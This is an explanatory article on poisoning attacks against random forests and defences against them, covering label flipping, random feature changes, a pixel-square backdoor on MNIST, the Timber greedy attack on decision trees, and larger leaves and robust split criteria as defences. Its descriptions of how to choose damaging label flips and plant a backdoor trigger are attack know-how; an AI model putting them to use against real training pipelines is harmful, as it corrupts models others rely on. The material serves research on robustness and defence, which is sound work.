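# Defences against poisoning of random forests, compared on accuracy, robustness and resource use

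## How a random forest learns and what poisoning changes

A random forest is a machine-learning model that sorts examples into classes by a vote among many decision trees. It learns from a training set, a table in which each row is one example (such as an email or a molecule), most columns hold features of that example, and one column holds its label, the class it belongs to. *Random Forests* (Leo Breiman, 2001) described the method in the form that programmers still use with small changes.

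The forest learns only from that table, so anyone who can change the table can change what the forest learns. Poisoning means altering training data so that the resulting model makes more errors, or errors that the attacker has chosen. In its simplest form, label flipping, the attacker changes the labels of some training examples but not their features. This is possible wherever outsiders supply the labels. Calzavara, Cazzaro and Vettori (2024), in *Timber! Poisoning Decision Trees*, give the example of a rogue mailbox whose owner reports spam as legitimate mail to a filter that learns from such reports. Defences differ in how much they reduce ordinary accuracy and how much time and memory they use.

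### Growing one tree

A classification tree is a branching series of tests. The first node, the root, holds all the training examples. Its test compares one feature with a threshold, sending examples at or below the threshold to the left child and the rest to the right. A candidate split pairs one feature with one threshold, and the simplest way to list the candidates is to take every value of every feature in the data. The algorithm scores each candidate, keeps the best, and repeats the search in each child with only the examples that reached it.

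The score rests on a measure of impurity, which is zero when all examples at a node share one label and highest when the classes are evenly mixed. scikit-learn's *Decision Trees*, a chapter in the manual of a widely used Python library, gives the two common measures. Let p_k be the share of the node's examples that belong to class k. Then:

Entropy: H = −Σ p_k log₂ p_k

Gini impurity: H = Σ p_k (1 − p_k)

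With two classes, entropy runs from 0 to 1 and Gini impurity from 0 to 0.5. The information gain of a split is the impurity of the node minus the average impurity of its two children, weighted by the number of examples in each:

G = H(node) − [ (n_left / n) · H(left) + (n_right / n) · H(right) ]

Growth stops when no candidate offers any gain, or when the tree reaches a limit the user has set, such as a maximum depth. The last node on each path is a leaf, which returns the majority label of its training examples.

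Training uses labels twice, to calculate the gain of a split and to find the majority in a leaf, and a flipped label can do harm at either point. A leaf that contains only the flipped example returns the wrong label, but in a leaf with many examples the other labels can outvote it.

Take a node with eleven examples, six positive and five negative. Its best split sends four positives and one negative to the left, and two positives and four negatives to the right. The example comes from Calzavara and colleagues; the counts on the right are a reconstruction, and they reproduce every gain printed in the paper. The entropy of the node is 0.994, of the left child 0.722 and of the right child 0.918, so

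G = 0.994 − (5/11 × 0.722 + 6/11 × 0.918) = 0.165

Now flip one positive on the left. The left child holds three positives and two negatives, and its entropy rises to 0.971. The node as a whole has gone from six against five to five against six, which leaves its entropy where it was. The gain drops to

G = 0.994 − (5/11 × 0.971 + 6/11 × 0.918) = 0.052

Flipping one label in eleven removes more than two thirds of the entropy gain. The Gini gain, calculated from the same counts, falls from 0.108 to 0.035. Two of the attacker's four possible flips at this node increase the entropy gain instead.

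| Labels at the node | Left child (+/−) | Right child (+/−) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 4/1 | 2/4 | 0.165 |
| One positive flipped on the left | 3/2 | 2/4 | 0.052 |
| One negative flipped on the left | 5/0 | 2/4 | 0.445 |
| One positive flipped on the right | 4/1 | 1/5 | 0.311 |
| One negative flipped on the right | 4/1 | 3/3 | 0.072 |

A lower gain matters only if another split then has a higher one. Suppose a rival split on another feature would send four positives and two negatives left, and two positives and three negatives right. Its gain is 0.052, so the algorithm does not choose it. If the positive that the attacker flips falls on the left of the original split but on the right of the rival, the rival's right child becomes one positive and four negatives, and its gain rises to 0.165. The two splits have now swapped gains, so the tree divides this node on a different feature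 and builds the branches below it from different groups of examples.

Such reversals are rarer near the root, where one label among thousands has little effect on the gain. If every count in the example were a hundred times larger, the flip that lowered the gain by 0.113 would lower it only from 0.165 to 0.163. Calzavara and colleagues use this in their attack. Because a single flip usually leaves the upper tree intact and changes a small subtree further down, the attacker can test a flip by regrowing that subtree alone.

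### From one tree to a forest

Even without an attacker, small changes in the training data can produce a very different tree. A forest uses this instability by growing many different trees and combining their predictions. Breiman made the trees differ in two ways.

Each tree first receives its own bootstrap sample, which the algorithm builds by drawing n times at random, with replacement, from the n training examples. Some examples appear more than once and others not at all. A single draw misses a given example with probability 1 − 1/n, so n independent draws all miss it with probability (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which approaches 1/e, or about 0.368, as n grows. The probability that the example appears in the sample therefore approaches about 63.2%. It does so quickly, falling from 65.1% for ten examples to 63.2% for a thousand.

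A flipped label will appear in the samples of about 63 trees in a forest of 100. Each example appears once per sample on average (some twice or more, some never), so if 10% of the training labels are wrong, the expected share in each tree's sample is also 10%. Bootstrap sampling varies which wrong labels each tree receives but doesn't reduce their expected share. Breiman used the roughly one-third of examples left out of each sample to estimate the forest's error without a separate test set. Under poisoning, that estimate would also rely on altered labels.

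The trees also differ because the best split at each node is chosen using only a new random subset of the features. Breiman tried one feature per node and the whole-number part of log₂ M + 1, where M is the number of features, while scikit-learn uses the square root of M by default. For a spam dataset with 57 features, the logarithmic rule gives six and the square-root rule gives seven. In Breiman's version, each tree casts one vote and the forest predicts the class with the most votes, whereas scikit-learn averages the trees' class probabilities.

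Voting can achieve a great deal with poor voters. In one of Breiman's experiments, on artificial data with ten classes and 1,000 features, the individual trees were wrong about 65% of the time and the forest 3.0% of the time. He explained such results with an upper bound on the forest's error:

error ≤ ρ(1 − s²) / s²

Here s is the strength of the trees, the average margin by which votes for the right class exceed those for the most popular wrong class, and ρ is the average correlation between trees. The bound is loose (for the experiment just mentioned, it only limits the error to nearly 90%), but it shows that a forest needs trees that are right more often than they favour any one wrong class, and that err on different examples. Poisoning can damage both properties, because wrong labels weaken single trees, and since most trees train on any given wrong label, they may make the same mistake,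 which voting cannot cancel.

Gradient boosting, the other common way to combine trees, grows them in sequence and fits each new tree to the errors of the earlier ones. A flipped label that alters an early tree therefore alters what every later tree learns, whereas a forest's trees grow independently. Even so, boosting does not always suffer more. Breiman found that changing 5% of labels at random raised the error of AdaBoost, an early boosting method, more than that of a forest on eight of nine small datasets. In *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack* (2025), however, gradient boosting held up well while the forest's accuracy fell steadily.

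### Describing the attacker

A result on poisoning means little unless the reader knows what the attacker can alter, in how many examples, how the attacker chooses those examples, and what the attack is meant to achieve.

An attacker can change the labels or features of training examples, or both, or add new examples. *On the Robustness of Random Forest Against Untargeted Data Poisoning* (Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues, 2022) uses a training example with features 0, 10, 15, 0 and 1 and label 0 to illustrate changes to features and labels. An attacker might replace the 10 with 0, with 37 (a value typical of the other class) or with −1 (a value outside the valid range), or might change only the label, to 1. Of these kinds of change, only label changes substantially harmed forests in the paper's tests. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes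 an attack that adds examples to a spam filter's training data. The attacker sends junk messages full of words from ordinary mail, and once those messages enter the training set as spam, the filter begins to mistake ordinary mail for spam.

The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that have been altered. Calzavara and colleagues test rates from 1% to 10% and regard 10% as the highest rate a realistic attack would reach. Anisetti and colleagues test rates from 10% to 35%. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) covers rates from 5% to 20% and reports that forests hardly lose any accuracy.

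At a given poisoning rate, the damage depends heavily on which examples the attacker picks. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) separates random label flips, which need no knowledge of the victim's model, from flips of a strategically chosen subset. The strongest attack is the white-box attack, in which the attacker knows the training data, the algorithm and its settings. Even this attacker cannot feasibly find the best subset, because there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to pick 10 examples out of 1,000. Attackers instead use a greedy search, which tries each flip individually, keeps the most harmful one and repeats. Choosing 500 flips from 5,000 examples this way can mean growing 2.5 million trees, or 2.5 million forests if the victim is a forest. Faster rules choose examples by their features alone, without growing any trees, but do less damage.

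An untargeted attack is meant to lower overall accuracy, and a targeted attack is meant to change chosen predictions, such as how one sender's mail is classified. The distinction depends only on the attacker's goal. For example, Calzavara and colleagues let their attacker flip only positive labels, but the attack is untargeted because the attacker chooses flips by how much they reduce accuracy over all classes. In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a pattern during training and later presents inputs that carry it. All of these attacks differ from evasion, in which the attacker leaves the training data alone and manipulates the inputs to a trained model.

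### Measuring the damage

Accuracy is the share of test examples that a model classifies correctly, and in these experiments the test set stays unaltered. Clean accuracy is the test accuracy of a model trained on unaltered data; poisoned accuracy is that of a model trained on altered data. Anisetti and colleagues define the difference between them, for the same model configuration, as

Δ = poisoned accuracy − clean accuracy

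in percentage points. A negative Δ is a loss. Small positive values also occur, since a slightly different training set can happen to give a slightly better model.

Δ alone can make a weak model look good. If one forest's accuracy falls from 95% to 90% under attack and another's falls from 85% to 84%, the second has the better Δ (−1 against −5 percentage points) but is less accurate both with and without the attack. A defence that lowers clean accuracy can therefore look robust, so Δ should be reported with either the clean or the poisoned accuracy.

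Accuracy has its own blind spot when one class is much larger than the other. Musk2, a chemical dataset that appears in several poisoning studies, contains 1,017 musk molecules and 5,581 others. A model that answered "not musk" every time would score 84.6% and never find a musk. The F1 score exposes such a model. It combines precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct, with recall, the share of actual positives that the model finds:

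F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP counts true positives, FP false positives and FN false negatives. F1 runs from 0 to 1, and a model that never predicts "musk" scores 0. Calzavara and colleagues report F1 because their classes are unbalanced. Anisetti and colleagues instead discard examples from the larger class until the classes are the same size, which makes plain accuracy informative. A fall of 0.05 in F1 is therefore not the same as a Δ of −5.

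### Two families of defence

A defender can repair the data or change the model. Anisetti and colleagues call these dataset strengthening and model strengthening. Goldblum and colleagues make a similar distinction between detecting corrupted examples and training in a way that resists them.

Label sanitisation repairs the training data before the forest is trained and leaves the forest algorithm unchanged. It looks for suspicious labels, typically those that disagree with the labels of similar examples, and corrects or removes them. It can also wrongly change accurate labels that happen to be unusual, which harms a dataset even if nobody has attacked it.

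Defences that change the model try to limit the influence of wrong labels that remain in the training data. One approach alters how each tree chooses its splits or forms its leaves. Another replaces the single forest with a partitioned ensemble, in which several forests each train on a disjoint part of the data and decide by majority vote. A flipped label then affects only one of the forests, whereas in a single forest it reaches 63% of the trees. However, each forest in the ensemble has fewer examples to learn from.

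Some methods in either family also provide a certificate, which is a proof that a given prediction will stay the same under any training-set changes up to a stated number. The proof covers every possible set of changes within that limit, including those not tested in experiments.

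## How much damage poisoning does to an undefended forest

Poisoning can reduce an undefended forest's accuracy by less than one percentage point or by more than twenty. The loss depends on the poisoning rate, the number of classes and how the attacker picks the examples. *Protecting machine learning from poisoning attacks* (Bena, Anisetti and colleagues, 2025) lists eight earlier studies of label flipping on forests. Random flips are the natural place to start because they require no knowledge of the model.

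### Random label flips

Anisetti and colleagues tested random label flips on four two-class datasets. Besides Musk2, they used Spambase (emails), Android apps described by the system calls they make, and measurements from retinal images, some showing signs of diabetic eye disease. They trained forests with Weka, a Java machine learning library, first on the unaltered training set and then on copies with 10% to 35% of the labels flipped. They repeated the process five times and averaged the results.

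| Dataset | Training examples | Clean accuracy (%) | 10% flipped | 15% flipped | 20% flipped | 25% flipped | 35% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk2 | 1,628 | 91.9 | 88.4 | 85.2 | 84.3 | 80.5 | 69.5 |
| Android malware | 11,607 | 98.8 | 96.5 | 94.4 | 92.2 | 87.7 | 76.3 |
| Spambase | 2,901 | 94.9 | 91.7 | 90.1 | 88.8 | 86.8 | 77.5 |
| Diabetic retinopathy | 864 | 69.9 | 68.1 | 66.7 | 63.9 | 60.6 | 52.3 |

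The forests lose between 1.9 and 3.4 points at a 10% poisoning rate, and between 17 and 23 at 35%. The average Δ over the four datasets, calculated from the paper's tables, is −2.7 points at 10%, −6.6 at 20% and −20.0 at 35%. The loss grows faster than the poisoning rate, with 3.5 times as many flips causing more than seven times the loss, although Anisetti and colleagues describe the two as proportional.

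A rough model of voting shows why. Suppose a forest labels each new example by a vote among five similar training examples of the same true class, and the attacker has flipped each label independently with a probability equal to the poisoning rate. The vote is wrong when at least three of the five labels are flipped, which happens 0.9% of the time at a 10% rate, 5.8% at 20% and 23.5% at 35%. At low rates the correct labels nearly always outvote the wrong ones, but this protection weakens quickly as the rate rises, and at 50% the labels would carry no information.

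The retinopathy forest ends up closest to guessing, although it doesn't lose the most points. The classes are balanced, so guessing would score about 50%. This forest starts only 19.9 points above that and loses 17.6 of them at a 35% poisoning rate, which leaves it about 2 points better than guessing. The Android malware forest loses 22.6 points but keeps more than half of its lead over guessing. The retinopathy figures are also the least precise, since the test set has only 216 examples and the loss at a 10% rate amounts to about four of them.

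### Random changes to features

The same experiments included three feature changes made at random: zeroing (replacing values with 0), noising (replacing them with values typical of the other class) and out-of-ranging (replacing them with values outside the valid range). Anisetti and colleagues applied each attack to 10–35% of the training examples, changing 10–35% of the features in each. For a single forest, the average Δ was −0.16 points for zeroing, −0.51 for noising and −0.54 for out-of-ranging. Accuracy changed by less than 4.8 points in every configuration.

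Part of the reason is that these attacks change less of the data than their rates suggest. Even at the highest setting, they alter 35% of the features in 35% of the examples, or about 12% of the values in the table. In the Android malware data, about 92% of the values are already zero, so setting values to zero mostly changes nothing. An altered example also keeps its correct label and most of its original features, so a tree can still sort it by the unchanged features. This doesn't cover an attacker who designs the changes to mislead the forest, because the attacker here picked both examples and features blindly.

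### Why losses were much smaller on MNIST

*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, presented at a conference in March 2026, reports far smaller losses from label flips. It uses two collections of small greyscale images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing), each with ten classes. The experimenters drew 8,000 training images and 2,000 test images from each collection and trained a scikit-learn forest of 100 trees. They gave random wrong labels to a randomly chosen 5%, 10% or 20% of the training images.

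| Dataset | Clean accuracy (%) | 5% flipped | 10% flipped | 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 94.75 | 94.20 | 94.40 | 94.00 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 84.55 | 83.85 | 83.95 | 84.35 |

The forests' largest loss was 0.75 points, or 15 test images. Every figure comes from a single random seed, and the Fashion-MNIST forest lost less at a 20% rate than at 5%, so the differences between rates are probably noise. The flips did more damage to logistic regression, a simpler model, which lost 7.05 points on MNIST at a 20% rate.

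Mislabelling 20% of the training examples reduced these forests' accuracy by less than a point, but reduced the accuracy of Anisetti and colleagues' forests by 6.0 to 7.6 points. The amount of training data does not explain the difference, because the Android malware forest had 11,607 training examples, more than the 8,000 images here, and still lost 6.6 points. Nor does an easier task, since Fashion-MNIST has a lower clean accuracy than three of the four two-class datasets, yet its forest lost only 0.2 points. The choice of which examples to mislabel does not explain it either, because both groups picked them at random.

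The number of classes is a more likely explanation. With two classes, all the flipped labels go to the same wrong class, whereas with ten they are spread over nine, so any one wrong class is less likely to outvote the right one. In the five-vote model with 20% of labels flipped, a wrong class gets more votes than the right one 5.8% of the time with two classes and 0.4% of the time with ten, where ties add another 1.8%.

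This is probably only part of the explanation. At a 20% rate with ten classes, 80% of a class's examples keep the right label and about 2.2% get each wrong label, a lead of 78 percentage points. A two-class dataset has the same lead at a rate of 11%. If only this lead mattered, the two-class forests should have lost less than a point at a 10% rate, but they lost between 1.9 and 3.4. The software and the type of data also differed, and neither group varied the number of classes alone. Training the MNIST forest on two digits at a time, with everything else unchanged, would test the explanation directly.

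*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* warns against concluding that forests resist poisoning in general, and its other experiment supports the warning. In a backdoor attack on the same data, the experimenters drew a white 3 × 3 pixel square in the bottom right corner of some training images and relabelled those images as class 0. They then added the square to test images from the other nine classes. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the MNIST forest assigned all of these test images to class 0, and the Fashion-MNIST forest assigned 99.2% of them to it. Accuracy on ordinary test images fell by at most 0.7 points at any poisoning rate, so a defender who checked only that figure would have missed the attack.

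A forest can learn such a pattern because the corner of a digit image is normally black, so any one of the nine white pixels separates the poisoned images from nearly all the others. Under scikit-learn's default setting, each node considers a random 28 of the 784 pixels, which gives it about a 28% chance of considering at least one of the nine. Along a path of ten nodes, the chance that at least one node does so is about 96% (both percentages are calculated from the image size). The random choice of features therefore gives little protection against a pattern that spans several features.

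### Why trees need their own attack

When 10% of labels were flipped at random, the two-class forests lost at most 3.4 points. Calzavara and colleagues also tried random flips, but left them out of their published comparison because they did so little damage. An attacker who chooses which labels to flip can do more damage, but the usual way of choosing them doesn't work on trees.

Attackers can treat the poisoning of support vector machines, linear models and neural networks as a two-level optimisation problem. The inner level trains the model on the altered data, and the outer level searches for the alterations that give the trained model the largest error. When the trained model varies smoothly with its data, the attacker can compute a gradient, which shows in which direction and how fast the error would change with a small change to each part of the training set. The attacker can then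 improve many alterations at once, without retraining the model to test each one.

An attacker can't use gradients to choose which label to flip next, because a tree doesn't vary smoothly with its data. At each node, the algorithm picks the split with the highest gain. A small change in the data usually leaves the same split in first place, so the structure of the tree stays the same and the gradient is zero. Occasionally the change moves a different split into first place. A whole branch then changes at once, and no gradient exists at that point.

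The alternatives are greedy search and black-box attacks, which choose examples without looking at the model. Calzavara and colleagues test two black-box attacks. Entropy ranks training examples by a score based on entropy, while K-Medoids divides the examples into two clusters and chooses among them by distance. Both attacks select all their flips in one pass and finish within seconds.

### How Timber selects labels

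Timber, by Calzavara and colleagues, is the first white-box poisoning attack designed for decision trees. (Bena and colleagues reserve "white box" for attackers who also know about any defences, but the two definitions are equivalent for an undefended forest.) Timber uses the same greedy procedure as earlier attacks but needs less computation for each trial.

Timber starts by growing a tree on the unaltered data and marking the stable examples at every node. An example is stable at a node if flipping its label would leave that node's best split unchanged. Timber can work this out from counts, without regrowing the tree. A flip can change the gain of a given split in only four ways, depending on whether the label is positive or negative and which side of the split the example is on. The tree-growing algorithm already calculates the gain of every candidate split, so Timber calculates up to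 four more gains for each, one per type of flip. It then compares the best split with each of the others. If a type of flip would leave another split with a higher gain than the current best, the examples that match that type are not stable at the node. In the eleven-example node described earlier, the positive example whose flip makes the two splits swap gains is unstable.

To test a flip, Timber follows the example down from the root and stops at the first node where the example is not stable. The splits above that node and the branches the example never enters stay the same, so Timber regrows only the sub-tree that starts there. In the paper's illustration, that sub-tree has 400 of the tree's 1,000 training examples. Timber measures the accuracy of each resulting tree and makes the most harmful flip at the end of each round. Since each repaired tree is the same as one grown from scratch,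 Timber makes the same choices as plain greedy search.

For a forest, Timber marks the stable examples in each tree separately, regrows the affected sub-tree in each, and measures the loss on the vote of the whole forest. A faster variant stops each round at the first flip that lowers accuracy at all. It starts with the flips that need the least computation, which are those whose unstable nodes contain the fewest training examples.

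### What Timber costs and what it achieves

Calzavara and colleagues ran both searches at a poisoning rate of 10%, on 16 processor threads with a limit of ten hours. The times are for the full attack, and the scores are for forests trained before and after it.

| Dataset | Time, plain greedy | Time, Timber | F1, clean | F1, poisoned | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
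| Musk2 | over 10 h | 1 h 41 min | 0.88 | 0.39 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Wine | 3 h 21 min | 2 h 59 min | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Spambase | 6 h 55 min | 3 h 7 min | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Breast-Cancer | 2 min 38 s | 3 min 23 s | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.71 |

Timber saves more time when the unstable nodes lie further down the trees. On Musk2 and Spambase, more than 60% of the examples first become unstable at nodes that contain, on average, less than half of the training data, so most trials take little time. On Wine, fewer than 30% do, and Timber saves only about a tenth of the time. On Breast-Cancer, which has just 569 examples, the extra bookkeeping takes longer than the regrowing it avoids.

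The early-stopping variant finished Musk2 in 29 minutes, while plain greedy search with the same stopping rule took more than three hours. The variant also did more damage on Musk2 than Timber, lowering F1 to 0.34 compared with 0.39. This can happen because greedy search picks the most harmful flip in each round, and those flips together are not necessarily the most harmful set. Timber did more damage on the other three datasets. On Wine, for example, it lowered F1 to 0.58, while the early-stopping variant lowered it only to 0.70.

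Timber's selected flips clearly do more harm than random ones at the same rate. On Spambase, Timber lowered its forest's accuracy by 13 points, whereas random flips lowered the accuracy of Anisetti and colleagues' forest by 3.2 points. The forests and data preparation differed, so the ratio between these figures is only a rough guide. Selecting flips can also do substantial damage with little computation. On Musk2, the Entropy attack, which does not use the model, lowered F1 to 0.49 within seconds, about 80% of the reduction that Timber achieved in an hour and 41 minutes.

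The Musk2 result looks less surprising given how few positive examples the dataset contains. Calzavara and colleagues let the attacker flip only positive labels, and their published scores are consistent only with musk as the positive class. A training set with 80% of the data contains about 5,280 examples, each describing one possible shape of a molecule, and about 810 of them are musks. A 10% flip rate allows about 530 flips, enough to relabel roughly 65% of the musks. On Spambase, where the positive class makes up 39% of the data, the same rate covers about a quarter of that class. After the attack on Musk2, the forest's accuracy is 88%, only about three points higher than always predicting "not musk", and the fall in F1 shows that it has largely stopped finding musks. Without a figure for random flips within the same class, it is unclear how much of this comes from Timber's selection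 of labels to flip and how much from relabelling most of a small class.

This experiment also used unusually small forests, with 7 to 15 trees depending on the dataset, compared with 100 in the MNIST experiment. Calzavara and colleagues grew them without bootstrap sampling, so every flipped label reached every tree, whereas in an ordinary forest it would reach about 63% of them. Using so few trees reduces the computation the attack needs, and both choices may make the forest easier to damage. Nobody has yet shown what Timber does to an ordinary forest of 100 trees.

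### Boosted trees

The shortcut in Timber depends on the trees being independent, so that the attacker can repair each one separately. Boosted trees are not independent, because a flip that alters an early tree also alters what the later ones learn. The attacker might have to regrow all the later trees in full, so regrowing only one sub-tree of the early tree would save little. Calzavara and colleagues leave an extension to boosted trees for future work. An attacker can still use plain greedy search against boosted trees, but has to retrain the model for every flip tested.

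## Growing trees that tolerate wrong labels

An attacker who flips each label with the same probability η (the noise rate), whatever the example's features and true class, produces symmetric label noise. Statisticians have long studied such noise because human error and faulty measurement also produce wrong labels. Their results suggest ways to grow trees that tolerate wrong labels without finding them first.

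### Why the best split survives random flips

Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry (2016), in *On the Robustness of Decision Tree Learning under Label Noise*, proved that random flips don't change the ranking of splits when nodes hold enough examples. Take a large node in which a share p of the examples is truly positive. A positive example keeps its label with probability 1 − η, and a negative one becomes positive with probability η, so the share of positive labels becomes

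p′ = (1 − η)p + η(1 − p) = η + (1 − 2η)p

With two classes, Gini impurity is 2p(1 − p). Putting p′ in place of p gives

H′ = (1 − 2η)² · 2p(1 − p) + 2η(1 − η)

The last term is the same for the node and for both children. A split sorts examples by their features, so flipping labels doesn't change which examples go left or right. The constant therefore cancels when the algorithm subtracts the children's average impurity from the node's, which leaves

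G′ = (1 − 2η)² · G

Every candidate split's gain shrinks by the same factor, so the best split on the true labels is still the best on the noisy ones. The factor is 0.64 at a noise rate of 10%, 0.36 at 20% and 0.04 at 40%. If the eleven-example node described earlier held eleven thousand examples in the same proportions, random flips at a 20% rate would lower the Gini gain of its best split from 0.108 to 0.039 and the rival split's gain from 0.035 to 0.013.

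In a node of ordinary size, the wrong split can still rank first by chance. According to Ghosh and colleagues, the number of examples needed to rank two splits reliably at noise rate η grows with 1/(1 − 2η)², so 40% noise requires nine times as many as 20% noise. In their experiment on an artificial checkerboard pattern, a tree reached 95% accuracy with 400 training examples at 20% noise and needed 4,000 at 40%, which is close to the predicted ratio.

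The ranking also stays the same under misclassification impurity, the share of a node's examples outside its largest class. Entropy has no such guarantee. Ghosh and colleagues describe a node with 30% positives and two possible splits. The even split puts half the examples on each side, with 10% positives on the left and 50% on the right. The uneven split puts 30% of the examples on the left, with 1% positives, and the rest on the right, with 42%. These proportions give the uneven split the higher entropy gain on clean labels (0.169 against 0.147), but the even split has the higher gain at 40% noise (0.0047 against 0.0042). Ghosh and colleagues suspect that such cases are rare, because entropy usually picked the same split with and without noise in their simulations.

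### Why small leaves are the weak point

Random flips also shrink the majority's lead in a leaf, by the factor 1 − 2η, but don't reverse it if the leaf is large. In a small leaf, chance can reverse it. The earlier model of a five-way vote extends to a leaf of n examples, k of them flipped, that all truly belong to one class:

P(wrong leaf) = Σ C(n, k) · ηᵏ · (1 − η)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over all k greater than n/2

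| Examples in the leaf | 10% noise | 20% noise | 30% noise | 40% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.8% | 16.3% | 31.7% |
| 11 | 0.03% | 1.2% | 7.8% | 24.7% |
| 51 | under 0.001% | under 0.001% | 0.14% | 7.4% |

Leaves that contain both classes need more examples. Ghosh and colleagues prove that a leaf keeps its majority with probability at least 1 − δ if

n ≥ 2 ln(1/δ) / (ρ²(1 − 2η)²)

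where ρ is the majority's lead in the true labels. For a pure leaf, 20% noise and a 1% risk of error, this gives 26 examples, twice as many as the exact calculation requires. For a leaf divided 60 to 40, it gives 640.

Random forests normally let each tree grow until a leaf can hold a single example, and Wilton and Ye (2023) did the same in *Robust Loss Functions for Training Decision Trees with Noisy Labels*. If a fraction η of the training labels is wrong, such a tree passes on wrong labels at the same rate, so a tree with clean accuracy A has an expected accuracy under noise of A(1 − η) + (1 − A)η. We can check this against their results on Covertype, a dataset of forest land with 464,809 training examples. The figures are test accuracies in per cent for a two-class version of the data, with Gini splits.

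| Covertype | No noise | 10% noise | 20% noise | 30% noise | 40% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tree, calculated | 95.1 | 86.1 | 77.0 | 68.0 | 59.0 |
| One tree, measured | 95.1 | 84.9 | 75.4 | 66.5 | 58.0 |
| Forest of 100 trees, measured | 97.8 | 95.1 | 89.2 | 79.6 | 66.2 |

The tree's measured result stays within two points of the calculated one, so wrong labels in the leaves account for nearly all of the damage. Having almost half a million examples doesn't help if each leaf still holds only one. The forest does better because its trees group a test example with different neighbours, so voting partly averages out the wrong labels, as a larger leaf would.

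Wilton and Ye's results also help explain why forests lost so little accuracy on MNIST. They trained forests on the same 60,000 digit images, first with ten classes and then with only two, odd and even. At 40% noise, the ten-class forest lost 0.7 points and the two-class forest lost 13.4. With K classes and a noise rate of η, the majority's lead shrinks by the factor 1 − Kη/(K − 1), which at 40% noise is 0.56 for ten classes and 0.20 for two. The number of classes therefore matters a great deal at high noise rates, but at 20% noise even the two-class forest lost only 0.4 points. Anisetti and colleagues' forests lost 6.0 to 7.6 points at that rate, so most of the difference must come from something else in the data or the training.

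### What larger leaves cost

The simplest remedy is to set a minimum leaf size. When Ghosh and colleagues trained trees on 20,000 checkerboard examples, a minimum of 50 examples per leaf was enough to withstand 30% noise, which agrees with the leaf calculation. They then tested forests of 100 trees with the same minimum on six real datasets, averaging ten runs. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

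| Dataset | No noise | 10% noise | 20% noise | 30% noise | 40% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 96.1 | 96.0 | 96.3 | 94.7 | 91.9 |
| German credit | 69.0 | 69.1 | 69.3 | 69.2 | 69.2 |
| Splice (DNA) | 94.6 | 93.9 | 93.0 | 91.8 | 81.9 |
| Spambase | 91.8 | 91.9 | 91.5 | 91.7 | 88.7 |
| White wine | 76.6 | 76.2 | 76.2 | 75.5 | 71.1 |
| Magic (telescope data) | 85.8 | 85.8 | 85.6 | 85.3 | 82.7 |

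Averaged over these results, Δ is −0.2 points at 10% noise, −0.3 at 20% and −4.7 at 40%. Anisetti and colleagues' forests lost 2.7 points at 10% and 6.6 at 20%, but on different datasets.

The forest probably looks most robust on German credit only because it has learned almost nothing there. The dataset has 1,000 loan applicants, 700 of them in the larger class, so a model that always predicted that class would score about 70%. Ghosh and colleagues trained on about 600 applicants, and with at least 50 in each leaf, a tree can have at most twelve leaves. *Increasing diversity in Random Forest learning algorithm via imprecise probabilities* (Abellán, Mantas and colleagues, 2018) measured 76.1% on the same dataset using ordinary forests without noise. On a dataset this small, requiring at least 50 applicants per leaf seems to lower clean accuracy by about seven points.

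On Spambase, the forest with large leaves is less accurate on clean data than Anisetti and colleagues' forest, at 91.8% compared with 94.9%. With 10% label noise the two are almost level, at 91.9% and 91.7%, and with 20% the forest with large leaves is ahead by 91.5% to 88.8%. The studies used different software and class proportions, so the noise level at which large leaves become more accurate is only approximate. Still, the results suggest that a defender who expects only a few per cent of the labels to be wrong should use a minimum leaf size below 50.

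A depth limit gives less control over leaf size. A tree of depth six has at most 64 leaves, so with 2,901 training examples the average leaf holds at least 45, but uneven splits can still leave some leaves with a single example. Pruning is more selective because it starts with a full tree and removes only the branches that do not improve accuracy on examples held back from training. The labels of those examples may also be wrong, but symmetric noise turns a true accuracy A into a measured accuracy of A(1 − η) + (1 − A)η, so the more accurate version of the tree still tends to score higher. Both methods lower clean accuracy when they remove a branch that captured a real pattern. None of the three studies measured this loss, because they all used unpruned trees of unlimited depth.

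Leaf size may also explain why two studies disagree about support vector machines. In Ghosh and colleagues' experiments, support vector machines lost more accuracy than forests at high noise rates, but *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack* found the opposite. In the latter study, the forest's accuracy fell almost linearly up to a poisoning rate of about 60%, roughly as it would with very small leaves. Gradient boosting, which held up better, usually grows shallow trees whose leaves hold many examples.

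### Split criteria that stop earlier

A fixed minimum applies the same limit everywhere in the tree. A split criterion can instead stop growth only where the remaining differences between labels look like noise. Wilton and Ye study this through loss functions, which set the penalty for each wrong prediction. Each loss corresponds to an impurity measure, and the losses they call conservative all correspond to misclassification impurity.

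A tree that chooses splits by misclassification error stops splitting a node when no split would change the majority class in either child. For example, a node with 80 positives and 20 negatives might have a split that sends 50 positives and 5 negatives to the left, and 30 positives and 15 negatives to the right. The Gini gain is 0.029, so an ordinary tree may use the split. The misclassification gain is zero, because positives are the majority on both sides. Stopping here avoids fitting the 20 negatives if their labels were flipped, but if the labels are correct, the tree may miss a pattern that further splits would have revealed.

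Wilton and Ye therefore designed an adjustable measure, the negative exponential impurity. For two classes, with H as the Gini impurity, it is

min { 1 − max pₖ , λ√(H/2) }

At λ = 1 this is misclassification impurity, while smaller values bring it closer to the square root of Gini impurity. At λ = 0.5, the two expressions are equal when the smaller class makes up 20% of the node. A split then gains nothing if both children have the same majority class and less than 20% of the other class. The experimenters chose λ from five values by training on 80% of the noisy training set and checking accuracy on the rest.

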